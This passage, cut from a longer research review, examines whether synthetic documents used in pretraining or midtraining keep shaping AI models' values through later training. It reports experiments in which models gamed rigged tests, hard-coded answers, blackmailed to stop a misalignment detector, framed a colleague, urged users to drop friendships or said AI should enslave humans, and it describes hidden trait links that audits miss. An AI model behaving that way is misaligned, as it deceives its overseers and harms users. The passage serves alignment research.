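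Anyone auditing the overridden model by talking to it would conclude that its values were intact. Reminders don't easily bring the behaviour back. Telling Charter-trained Gemma 27B models to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the Charter by name, led to no significant improvement. Only a prompt that listed the rules in full helped.

Replacing supervised examples with reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence, even when the training cases were all ambiguous. The team used Gemma 4 26B and added the parameter changes from midtraining to Google's finished assistant so that it could reason before answering. With supervised training, the Charter documents raised Charter choices by 34 points according to the paper's text, or 20 according to its full results table. With reinforcement learning without reasoning, the difference from the control was only 8 points, and both the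 Charter-trained model and the control came to prefer the cheapest crew.

A possible reason is that, as in the toy model of reinforcement learning described earlier, the more common of two equally rewarded strategies became more common still. Before this training, the Charter-trained model chose the cheapest crew in 32 per cent of the conflicting cases and the Charter's crew in 26 per cent, so the Coin strategy started with a small lead.

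In the version that reasoned before answering, the documents' modest benefit shrank slightly over 256 steps. The model often used the Charter in its reasoning to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could have seen only in the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The team couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

### Why so few examples were enough

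The motives survived 100 million tokens of instruction data and collapsed after 164 examples. A simplified model shows how both can be true. Suppose the clerk follows the Charter with weight w and seeks profit with weight 1 − w. The probability that it gives answer y is

$$p(y) = w\,p_C(y) + (1-w)\,p_K(y)$$

where p_C is the probability of that answer under the Charter and p_K under profit-seeking. Training on an example pushes w in proportion to

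$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial w} = \frac{p_C(y) - p_K(y)}{p(y)}$$

The answer in an ambiguous example is equally likely under both motives, so the numerator is zero and none of the 8,028 ambiguous examples moves w. If w is 0.9 and the answer in a contradicting example is 5 per cent likely under the Charter and 95 per cent likely under profit-seeking, the push on w from that one example is (0.05 − 0.95)/0.14, or about −6.4.

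Describing the contradicting examples as 2 per cent of the data is therefore misleading, because they were the only examples that carried any information about motive. The model had learned a strong expectation from the documents, and all the direct evidence that followed contradicted it.

Two further results from Baines and colleagues fit this reading. In one, 10 per cent of the examples favoured the Charter, 10 per cent favoured profit, and the rest were ambiguous. The unambiguous examples removed most of the documents' effect in both directions, leaving the models closer together.

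The other reproduces an experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which every training example reflects the model's specification except for a chosen share that violates it. Here 2 per cent of the examples is also a small share of the informative ones. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding 2 per cent violating examples raised misaligned behaviour in agentic tests from 6 to 31 per cent in the model trained on documents, and from 44 to 65 per cent in the model trained without them. The documents' advantage fell from 38 to 34 percentage points, so nearly 90 per cent of it remained.

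Enough violating examples removed that protection. When 20 per cent of the examples violated the specification, the model with documents had a misalignment rate of 67 per cent, the same as the model before any of this training. Qwen3-32B returned to its starting level only when 80 per cent did. Baines and colleagues found both models more sensitive to violating examples than the original paper had reported. They attribute the difference mainly to the original paper's dose experiment, where misalignment started close to the untrained model's rate and so had little room to rise.

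*Constitutional midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence. As Baines and colleagues summarise it, documents about a constitution had positive effects in several settings, but weaker ones when models had to resist active pressure or conflict after SFT. Pressure in a prompt is not training, so it isn't override in the sense used here. But it does give the model a reason to act differently, and a model whose later training never rewarded holding firm may resist it only weakly.

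The simplified model wrongly predicts no wash-out, because generic instructions contain nothing about the Charter or animals. In a real network, the parameters behind a motive also serve other purposes, so an update that improves recipe writing can disturb them. Generic data is also rarely quite neutral. The answers in de la Fuente and Conmy's later training came from a model without the alignment training, and even an answer about gardening carries traces of the character that wrote it. Each example pushes the model only slightly, but the pushes are in the same direction and can add up over thousands of examples.

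## Documents that change what later training teaches

Documents can affect what a model learns next even when they have no visible effect on its behavior. Hu and colleagues report an example in an appendix. They fine-tuned models that had been trained on the pro-hacking documents, the anti-hacking documents or neither, using supervised training that taught only helpfulness. Afterwards all of the models rarely reasoned about reward, so the documents' effect appeared to have disappeared.

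The team then turned its office-style tasks into a reinforcement learning environment. A grader model accepted both honest solutions and hacks that technically met the request. Every model began to hack more, but the ones trained on pro-hacking documents also reasoned about maximising reward much more often than the rest.

The grading rule did not favour that reasoning. The models had learned similar behaviour from the same rewards, and the documents seem to have affected the motive they learned with it. Baines and colleagues saw something similar when their models learned from ambiguous examples either to follow the Charter or to choose the lowest price, depending on the documents.

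A small remaining difference may also have grown, since in the toy model of reinforcement learning the more common of two equally rewarded strategies becomes even more common. Another possibility is reversion, in which the training weakened what supervised fine-tuning had put over the old disposition. The team did not run the same models through reinforcement learning unrelated to hacking, so the experiment can't rule out reversion.

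### Training one trait and getting another

Cleaner evidence comes from experiments that use an invented link between two traits. Jose and Stastny describe one experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* in which the documents connected a preference for certain cheeses with pro-American values. Later training on one trait brought out the other.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show that this can go wrong. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three fictional characters, in formats such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Each character has two traits. Ducky, for instance, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, on these documents mixed with ordinary web text, then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that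 showed only the first trait.

The second trait never appeared after training on the documents alone or after fine-tuning alone. After both, it appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the character and the model. For example, a model fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

| Character | Trait in the fine-tuning | Second trait | Second trait after fine-tuning on a similar but different trait | Second trait when a prompt asks for the first | Third trait, linked only to the second |
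|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Loves owls | Loves acacia trees | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 56% | 100% |
| Quanquer | Interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 47% | 71% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 4% ("Mickey" style), 0% (teacher style) | 45% | 64% |

The column for similar traits shows that the effect is selective. Fine-tuning a Quanquer model to be interested in chemistry rarely made it want to conquer anyone. For Acaciawl, though, the documents taught some of this selectivity directly, because the brief for writing them included the claim that anyone whose favourite animal is not an owl has no particular preference among trees.

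For the last column, the team added a second set of documents about a new character. Ducky's documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and the new set paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then made the model recommend whisky in 64 per cent of answers. The team used a language model to check that no single document mentioned both the rubber-duck style and recommending whisky, so someone could read every document in the corpus without finding one that explained the whisky recommendations.

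These are small experiments, with ten test questions per trait and ten answers to each. The fine-tuning also came straight after training on the documents, so we don't know whether the links would survive a long round of ordinary post-training in between.

### How a hidden disposition affects what a model infers

One explanation is the persona selection model, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) summarises. On this view, pretraining teaches a language model to play many characters, and post-training builds the assistant out of them. Fine-tuning examples then serve as evidence about which character is speaking.

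In an idealised version, each character k has a weight w, and the examples change the weights according to Bayes' rule:

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k L_k}{\sum_j w_j L_j}$$

where L is the probability that the character would have given the answers in the examples. Suppose that after the documents the model gives Ducky a weight of 0.1 per cent and an ordinary assistant the rest. If Ducky discourages friendships every time, the model as a whole does so once in a thousand answers, and a test of 100 answers would miss it nine times out of ten.

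If Ducky is ten times as likely as the ordinary assistant to give each rubber-duck answer in the fine-tuning data, Ducky's weight rises to about 9 per cent after two examples, 50 per cent after three and 99 per cent after five. Without the documents, the model would not have learned about Ducky, and the best explanation of the same examples would be a playful assistant with no views on friendship.

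Gradient descent does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, and a network can also learn the rubber-duck style as a separate habit, which may be why the second trait appeared in only some answers. The prompt results in the table fit this account well, because a prompt that asks for the first trait is also evidence about who is speaking. They also mean that these links affect more than later learning, since by the definitions used earlier, the second trait was already present in some contexts before any fine-tuning.

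Minder and colleagues found the converse, that the alignment benefits of a persona taught in pretraining shrank when the post-training examples did not express the same persona. They taught the persona's values through short first-person reflections inserted into pretraining documents.

### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

Some links between traits exist without anyone deliberately creating them. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unexplained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions mostly unrelated to code, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this. Broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour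 is called emergent misalignment.

The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. It did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for purposes such as teaching. It did appear in a base model, so the link between writing bad code and being a bad character does not require a developer's post-training and presumably comes from pretraining.

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and the developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. Similarly, telling models during training that they were malicious and evil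 almost removed the broad misalignment caused by three narrow datasets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks.

Tan and colleagues think inoculation works because the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. But Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training prompts.

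### Documents that excuse cheating

An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the training prompts. It can also distort training, for instance by making a model cheat sooner. Jose and Stastny asked whether training on documents beforehand could give the same protection without any change to the later training.

They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. One is a magazine essay dated 2035 about the "Cooperative Debugging Paradigm", a fictional approach that bases safety on AIs finding loopholes. They mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary ones and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture once.

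The team then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose test cases were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described how to cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. The team ran this training five times on the original model and four times on the model trained on the documents.

They scored the results for misalignment from 0 to 1, averaging ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which an automated auditor probed the model for bad conduct. One scenario gave the model a chance to blackmail someone to stop the launch of a system that could detect misalignment, and another gave it a chance to frame a colleague.

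The documents succeeded on the behavioural tests of belief depth described earlier. The document-trained model also judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. Yet after the models learned to cheat, the runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. The document-trained models were worse on all ten measures.

Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the rate of misaligned behavior in the blackmail scenario from around 0 to around 0.9, which adds about 0.09 to the average. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and they note that critics have called this kind of scenario unrealistic. The next table therefore leaves out the blackmail scenario.

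| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was four times as large with the documents. When the team fixed the flaws in the environment that made cheating work, the document-trained model reached only 0.334, so most of its increase came from learning to cheat.

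Without the documents, cheating did little harm to the original model on these nine measures, so even a perfect inoculation could have removed an increase of only 0.033. The experiment was therefore much better able to detect harm from the documents than benefit.

The document-trained model started cheating sooner, but Jose and Stastny argue that it didn't get more practice at cheating. Learning stops once the model cheats on every attempt at a problem and earns full reward, so each run gets about the same amount of training in cheating, whenever the cheating begins. Misalignment in the document-trained runs stayed flat once the model was cheating on every attempt, as expected if learning had stopped.

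The inoculation prompts that prevented misalignment in the original model also worked on the document-trained model, but less reliably. One prompt told the model that passing the grading script was its only goal, and another added that reward hacking was "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". The first was unreliable on the document-trained model, even though it was consistent with what the documents had taught.

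This result is some evidence against the idea that inoculation works by making a trait unsurprising. Cheating should have been less surprising to the document-trained model, since it cheated sooner and approved of cheating more. If surprise were all that mattered, the documents should have helped at least a little.

### Can documents break a link as well as make one?

Jose and Stastny ran the experiment on consequentialist ethics, described earlier, as a control to check that documents could affect this kind of training at all. It used about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens). One was a museum label that cited an invented correlation of 0.89, across 137 AI models, between exploiting loopholes and judging acts by their results.

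The control used less than a third as much text as the main experiment, yet it steered the model's ethics as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, documents can add an association but cannot override an existing one of comparable depth. Before the control experiment, learning to cheat didn't make the model more consequentialist, so the documents had no existing association to override. The link between cheating and general misconduct came from pretraining, which uses thousands of times as much text.

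The persona account suggests that the difference is one of degree. Suppose that training makes a model cheat, and that two kinds of character could explain this, one with a certain trait and one without it. The odds that the model ends up with the trait are

$$\frac{w_{\text{with}}}{w_{\text{without}}} \times \text{effect of the documents}$$

As an invented example, suppose that the documents multiply or divide these odds by 4. If a new association starts at even odds, the documents raise the chance of the trait from 50 to 80 per cent. If an existing association starts at 80 per cent, documents of the same strength working against it lower the chance to 50. The odds change by the same factor in both cases, but in the second the model is still as likely as not to be misaligned, so a partial success at breaking an association could look like failure.

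The document-trained models ended up worse than the others. If the documents had merely been too weak, these models would have ended up level with the others or slightly better, so the documents must have made a bad outcome more likely. More of the same text might have made the results even worse.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break. One possible reason is that the magazine essay has to mention reward hacking and misalignment together repeatedly to deny that the first is a symptom of the second. O'Brien and colleagues cite research that found models learn negated statements poorly from text of this kind.

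The essay also praises a different behaviour from the one the model later learned. The good AI in the essay finds a flaw in the instructions and reports it, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded the model for exploiting the flaw, whether or not it told anyone. A model that had absorbed the essay's distinction would have reason to see its own conduct as bad. The model judged its own cheating favourably, which is evidence against this reading, but those judgements may not have reflected how it saw its conduct.

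Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better. Similarly, Jose's earlier post, *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, suggests that complex traits may need quite detailed prompts.

Other results are consistent with the proposed rule without settling it. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in a paper on the generalisation of helpful-only fine-tuning, tried to prevent emergent misalignment with synthetic documents and example conversations about a constitution. As Jose and Stastny summarise the results, adding the documents brought no improvement over the conversations alone, and models trained with them misbehaved more in certain contexts. (This is a different experiment from the one with harmful requests rewritten as mathematics.)

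Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and all four became misaligned. The model that had seen documents about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining gave answers about as extreme as the others did. This shows that a large quantity of such documents is not enough by itself to prevent emergent misalignment. But the documents described AIs making good choices and weren't written to separate bad financial advice from general bad character, so the experiment did not directly test whether documents can break that link.

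*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a possible reason for the difficulty. Models can learn to misbehave only in the narrow way that their training data shows, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. A document that breaks the link would have to make the narrow solution easier to learn. A model may endorse the narrow reading when asked even if the narrow solution is no easier to learn.

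### A new token for bad behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the existing link alone and teaching the model a new link to a token that initially has no meaning. Some of the text they used demonstrates the behaviour, so the model is not learning purely from description.

1. They add a new "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model, Nemotron 3 Super.
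2. They train the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in quarantine mode, where it is permitted for research, and behave well everywhere else. Most of the documents are sample transcripts with a researcher's commentary. An equal amount of earlier pretraining text serves as replay.
3. They teach the model to chat, using 200,000 ordinary conversations (258 million tokens) that never mention the token.
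4. They fine-tune it on more than 18,000 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt that places it in quarantine mode.
5. They test it without the token.

The best-performing mixture of documents covered risky advice, rogue AIs and misuse by people. With it, the model gave misaligned answers to 21 per cent of questions like those in the training data and 17 per cent of questions in other tests. A model with the same quarantine prompt but without the documents did so for 49 and 41 per cent, no better than a model with neither. Harmless features of the same training data, such as answering in German or Shakespearean English, still carried over.

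The third step matters for survival because the association lasted through 258 million tokens of unrelated conversation and then changed what the model learned from the dangerous advice.

The method also worked in reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice. Misalignment rose almost to its maximum without protection but stayed near zero in every run with the mixed documents. Inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. When the training also rewarded following instructions about format, however, inoculation prompting did better than the mixed documents. Some of the midtrained models' misalignment became tied to the format, so it reappeared when a test question included such instructions.

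It is less clear that the documents' meaning was responsible. The team tried versions in which quarantine mode made the AI talk constantly about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or made no difference. These versions cut misalignment by an average of 13 percentage points on the broader tests, compared with 20 for the documents about bad behaviour. The gap was wider on questions like those in the training data, at 9 points against 32. Much of the broader protection may therefore come from giving the model any distinctive context to which it can attach new behaviour.

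The barrier is also incomplete. When the team changed the test prompt to say in ordinary words, without the special token, that the assistant was in "quarantine mode", misalignment on questions like the training data rose from 21 to 51 per cent. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, none of these prompts led to misaligned answers on those questions.

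In a series of models trained on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of documents, misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens and rose with larger amounts. One explanation the team offers is that, in larger amounts, the many descriptions of bad behaviour outweigh the condition attached to them.

This is consistent with the rule that documents can only add associations, because the method works by adding one. The developer also has to put the token in the training prompts, so the method requires the control over later training that Jose and Stastny wanted to do without. Ordinary inoculation prompting matched or beat the method in most comparisons.

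Tan and colleagues had already tested this idea with example conversations instead of documents. They taught a small model that it speaks Spanish when told it is Bob and writes in capitals when told it is Alice. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals. A learned association can replace a direct instruction, but it is hard to predict how well it will work.

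### How far the evidence on breaking links goes

The experiment on excusing cheating used one model, one environment and a LoRA adapter. Updating every parameter instead might change how the model generalises. The reinforcement learning lasted 24 steps and taught two simple cheats. Jose and Stastny also point out that the link between cheating and misalignment may be unusually strong because pretraining text often discusses reward hacking in connection with dangerous AI.

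The documents also had an advantage they would not have in practice. Llama 3.3 70B was already a finished assistant when it was trained on them, and reinforcement learning followed directly. In a normal pipeline, supervised fine-tuning would come between the two and might weaken the documents' influence, whether good or bad.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes the idea behind inoculation prompting and is used in training Claude, so a much larger effort of this kind may already be under way. Jose and Stastny accept that it could succeed where theirs failed. A useful test would be to take several pairs of traits, measure how strongly a model already connects each pair, and find how much text it takes to weaken each connection. If the amount rises smoothly with the strength of the connection, documents can break these connections given enough text. If misalignment gets worse at every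 amount tested, as the results on cheating suggest it might, the wording of the documents needs attention first.

### Looking for links before training brings them out

A developer who doesn't know what a model has read could fine-tune copies of it on many different traits and check each copy for side effects. Hahm and colleagues recommend testing under a range of such conditions, but this takes many training runs. Their results suggest trying prompts first, which requires no fine-tuning. Prompting a model to show one trait brought out the hidden one in about half of its answers, while a model that hadn't been trained on the documents never showed it.

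They also shifted the model's internal activations in the direction associated with the first trait. This brought out the second trait in up to 90 per cent of answers, although only at certain layers and strengths. The effect remained when they removed the part of that direction that overlapped with the second trait's direction, so the similarity between the two directions doesn't fully explain the link.

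The researchers could remove a hidden trait if they knew what it was. They trained the model to assign lower probability to 1,000 example answers that showed the hidden trait, then fine-tuned it on the first trait as before. The hidden trait no longer appeared at all. But in the whisky example, they could not have identified the hidden trait from any document.

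## Early or late: how the insertion point affects survival

Most experiments so far have added their documents late, to a finished base model or a finished assistant, because that takes less compute. For their main models, Tice and colleagues instead spread the documents throughout base training. There are reasonable arguments that early insertion should make a disposition last longer, and also that late insertion should.

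### The case for late text and the case for early text

The argument for inserting text late in pretraining rests on wash-out, meaning that unrelated training disturbs what a model learned before. If this damage builds up with the number of steps, and nothing protects what the model learned earlier, then what it learned last is the least damaged when pretraining ends. Post-training is too short to do as much damage as a whole pretraining run.

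*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) provides direct evidence of this overwriting for single documents. Its experiment placed single copies of documents at known points in the training of OLMo 2, an open model, and measured how much better the model predicted the text than a control that had not seen the copy. The earliest copies kept 21 per cent of their peak effect to the end of training and the latest kept 82 per cent, yet early and late copies were by then about equally detectable.

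The learning rate explains how both can be true. This is the size of the step a model takes in response to each batch of text, and it usually falls as training goes on. The effect at the end is the product

$$E_{\text{end}}(t) = p(t)\,s(t)$$

where t is the time of insertion, p the peak effect just after it, and s the share of the peak that survives. If the end effect is the same for all t while s rises from 0.21 to 0.82, then p must fall by a factor of about four. An early document makes a big mark and loses most of it, and a late one makes a small mark and keeps most of it. These are traces of the wording of single documents, though. Thousands of documents with the same message reinforce each other, and their common message may fade more slowly than their wording.

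One argument for inserting documents early is that models form their general-purpose representations early and reuse them afterwards, so text present at that stage can help shape them. Knowledge with its own representations should be harder to disturb than knowledge that shares them with other subjects. (The same idea appeared earlier as an explanation of why models trained on some 4chan text were easier to detoxify.) Documents scattered through pretraining also appear among many kinds of text, so a model may tie the disposition to more contexts than it would if it saw them in a short block at the end.

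In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested how early exposure affects whether skills survive later training. They pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on music data, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some models also trained on part of the music data during pretraining. When post-training continued until it brought no further gain, all the models predicted music about equally well. After the chemistry training, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music.

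Those models had also seen more music in total, so the team ran a version in which every model saw each music token exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Saving all the music for post-training gave the best result immediately afterwards. Moving some of it into pretraining gave a worse result at that point but a better one after the chemistry training. The experiment measured how well a model predicts held-out text, which is very different from whether it blackmails people. But it does show that two models can look the same when retention is measured at the end of post-training and still differ in how much they lose later.

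The two arguments are compatible, because late text could have a larger effect when base training ends and early text could lose less of its effect afterwards.

### The same kind of document at three stages

Tice and colleagues compared three schedules for training on synthetic documents. The main models had them throughout, about 5.5 billion tokens in total. Another pair had 500 million tokens of them, only during midtraining. A further pair finished midtraining normally, then trained on 1 billion more tokens, half synthetic documents and half replayed midtraining text. The team calls this last stage the final 1 per cent of base training, but 1 billion tokens out of 551 billion is nearer 0.2 per cent. In each pair, one model was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the other on documents about misbehaving AIs.

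The table gives rates of misaligned choices on the article questions. As before, the rates after post-training were measured with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant".

| Documents and stage | Before post-training | After | Effect before | Effect after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.7% | 41.0% | | | |
| Well-behaved, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | −35.5 points | −28.6 points | 81% |
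| Well-behaved, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | −38.7 points | −20.8 points | 54% |
| Well-behaved, last stage only | 0.9% | 14.4% | −43.8 points | −26.6 points | 61% |
| Misbehaving, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | +6.1 points | −14.2 points | Effect reversed |
| Misbehaving, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | +22.5 points | +5.8 points | 26% |
| Misbehaving, last stage only | 73.5% | 47.5% | +28.8 points | +6.5 points | 23% |

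Before post-training, the results fit the argument for late text. Documents that came later moved the model further, whether toward misaligned choices or away from them. The last stage took only about 240 updates, and depending on the documents, it either almost eliminated misaligned choices or raised them to nearly three in four.

The late models then lost more of the effect in post-training. For the well-behaved documents, retention was highest when the documents were present throughout, as expected from the argument for early text. But the last-stage model had such a large lead before post-training that it ended only slightly behind the model given documents throughout, with a ninth or less of the synthetic text. Without a system prompt, the rates were 13.2 per cent for documents throughout and 15.2 per cent for the last stage. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, they were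 9.3 and 9.4 per cent.

Neither argument explains why the midtraining-only model did worse after post-training than the last-stage model under all four system prompts. It saw the same documents slightly earlier, so it should have lost a little more by the first argument and a little less by the second. The difference may be due to concentration, since the documents made up about 1 per cent of its text but half of the text in the last stage.

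The misbehavior documents are the more worrying case, and with them only the late schedules produced a lasting increase. This was about 6 to 11 points over the control across the four system prompts. On the textbook questions, which the documents did not cover, the increase with the "AI assistant" prompt was 2.5 points for midtraining and 3.8 for the last stage, both too small to distinguish from zero. It was larger with the other prompts.

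A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so a rate of 47 per cent means post-training turned a model that preferred the misaligned action into one with hardly any preference. The control was also close to chance. Late documents about misbehaving AIs therefore had only a weak lasting effect.

The last-stage models give the cleanest comparison because each is identical to the control until its final billion tokens. In these models, good documents lost 39 per cent of their effect and bad documents lost 77 per cent, although both were added at the same point and in the same quantity. If wash-out were the only cause, with unrelated training pulling every model back towards the control, the two shares should have been about equal. Some part of post-training must also have pushed towards good behaviour, even though it barely changed the control.

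In another test, the team fine-tuned its finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The rates of misaligned choices stayed about where post-training had left them, whatever text the models had seen in pretraining. The earlier description of this test, which said the rates drifted back towards their levels before post-training, was wrong. The odd improvement in the model trained throughout on documents depicting misbehavior also persisted.

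### Reflections from the first token

The strongest evidence for starting early comes from Minder and colleagues, who, unlike Tice and colleagues, gave their early and late models the same amount of text. They began with a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, privacy and manipulation. A language model then read pretraining documents and wrote short first-person reflections on them, averaging 53 tokens, as an assistant with those values would. The team inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, after a special marker for the assistant, and set up training so that the rest of the document did not depend on the reflection.

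About a tenth of the documents carried a reflection, half of the annotated text being harmful material and half harmless. All together the reflections made up 0.55 per cent of 500 billion tokens. The team trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters:

1. ordinary pretraining with no reflections;
2. the same with harmful documents excluded from the loss;
3. reflections from the first token onwards;
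4. reflections only in midtraining, which here means the closing stage in which the learning rate falls to zero;
5. reflections from the first token, and all of them again in midtraining.

Every version then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers written to express the constitution's values.

Two of the tests measure values. One has 678 questions, each with four plausible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. The other uses published dilemmas in which an AI can choose a risky action such as deception or power-seeking. Neither the constitution nor the reflections were written for these dilemmas, so the dilemmas test whether the values extend to new situations.

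The model with reflections from the first token did better on both the constitution questions and the dilemmas. It scored 66.7 per cent on the constitution questions, compared with 55.2 for the ordinary model. On the dilemmas it chose the risky action 18 points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model with late reflections, which did no better than ordinary pretraining. When the team ranked the values each model favoured, truthfulness and justice came top for the models with early reflections, while the other models most favoured learning and creativity, which the constitution does not mention.

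For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests), however, late reflections worked as well as early ones or slightly better. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals the model later learns in post-training. Refusing harmful requests is also a fairly narrow habit, so it may not need the broad groundwork that a set of values does.

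The early advantage was very small before post-training. The gap to the ordinary model on the dilemmas was 2.8 points at the end of pretraining and 18.2 after supervised fine-tuning. A naive calculation gives a retention of 650 per cent, although the two tests used different prompts. This result is better treated as a case of documents steering later learning, since most of the reflections' effect on the model's choices appeared only with post-training. A developer who tested only the base model would have concluded that the reflections had done little.

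In the base models, reflections in midtraining cut risky choices from 67.1 to 56.9 per cent if the model had seen reflections from the start, but had little effect otherwise.

### Persona binding

Minder and colleagues use the term "persona binding" for the step in which post-training attaches the assistant to the character from pretraining. To see what it requires, they kept the prompts in the fine-tuning data but replaced the answers that expressed the constitution's values with the original answers from the public datasets. The advantage on the dilemmas depended on the answers that expressed those values. Changing the marker that opens the assistant's turn mattered much less.

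This limits what we can conclude from the experiment about survival. The early values did not survive post-training that did not address them. They affected the model's choices when post-training taught the same values again in the same voice, which an ordinary developer's data would not do by accident. By contrast, the effects of the documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues survived generic post-training, though the test questions were much closer to the documents.

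Some content carried over from pretraining alone. In the matched data, the answers cite the relevant articles of the constitution. For each of five articles, the team removed every fine-tuning example that cited it, so the model could know of it only from the pretraining reflections. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article 21 per cent as often as after the full fine-tuning, while the ordinary model never cited it. The early models also stayed ahead on both tests of values as the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data varied from none to 60 per cent.

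To test wash-out, the team then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them got worse at following the constitution and at the dilemmas, but the early models kept their lead. All versions also became much easier to jailbreak. On one set of plainly worded harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early insertion gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2 per cent and restored most of the lost values. This small amount of replay did more than the choice of insertion point, though it is only an option for developers who control the later training.

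### Do the results carry over to descriptions?

A reflection is a sample of the assistant speaking, so it is closer to a demonstration than to a description of how an AI behaves, and document-learned dispositions are supposed to form without demonstrations. The team also tried third-person reflections and plain summaries of the documents. Both versions did about as well as ordinary pretraining on the constitution questions and slightly better against jailbreaks.

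This is weak evidence against installing values early through description, because the team ran the test only on the smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Even first-person reflections raised that model's constitution score only from 26 to 37 per cent, where guessing gives 25, and lowered risky choices by 2 points. The test could not have detected an effect on the dilemmas that appears only in larger models. The third-person comments were also remarks on whatever document they interrupted, whereas the documents that changed behaviour in Tice and colleagues' experiments explain at length what an AI did and why. So starting early has an established advantage for text in a character's own voice. For descriptions, the best evidence is the comparison of stages above, in which the early start brought a modest gain with eleven times the text.

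### Starting safety measures partway through

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more finely. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. To a base of safe text, they added treated versions of harmful web pages from the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, after 60 per cent, or never. Some treated versions explained why the content was dangerous, some were conversations in which an assistant refused, and some carried a special tag marking harmful text.

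With ordinary sampling, models were safest both before and after instruction tuning when the safety material first appeared 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining. The differences between starting points were clearest after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, where starting at 20 per cent did best. The team guesses that a model absorbs safety lessons more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language, and that starting sooner may teach it shallow rules of thumb.

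The order reversed when text was generated with a method that uses the tag to discard any continuation the model expects to lead to harmful content. With this method, the models that had seen the tag from the start were the safest, both before and after the mathematics training. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in those models. It seems that an early start gave the model a clearer concept of harm, but that this did not by itself make the model avoid harm.

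None of these experiments tested documents that came early and then stopped. When Sam and colleagues began at zero, the treated text continued to the end, as it did for the early models in the other two studies. Their results show the value of starting early and continuing, but give little evidence about whether the effect of documents confined to the first fifth of pretraining would survive the other four-fifths. The experiment with single copies in OLMo 2 did isolate early text, and most of the effect was gone by the end.

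### What else changes with the timing

It is hard to move documents to another stage without changing something else.

| Study | Early version | Late version | Same amount of text? | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Documents through all of base training | Midtraining only, or a short last stage | No, 5.5B against 0.5B tokens | 6.9B |
| Minder and colleagues | Reflections from the first token | The same reflections in midtraining | Yes | 1.7B and 3B |
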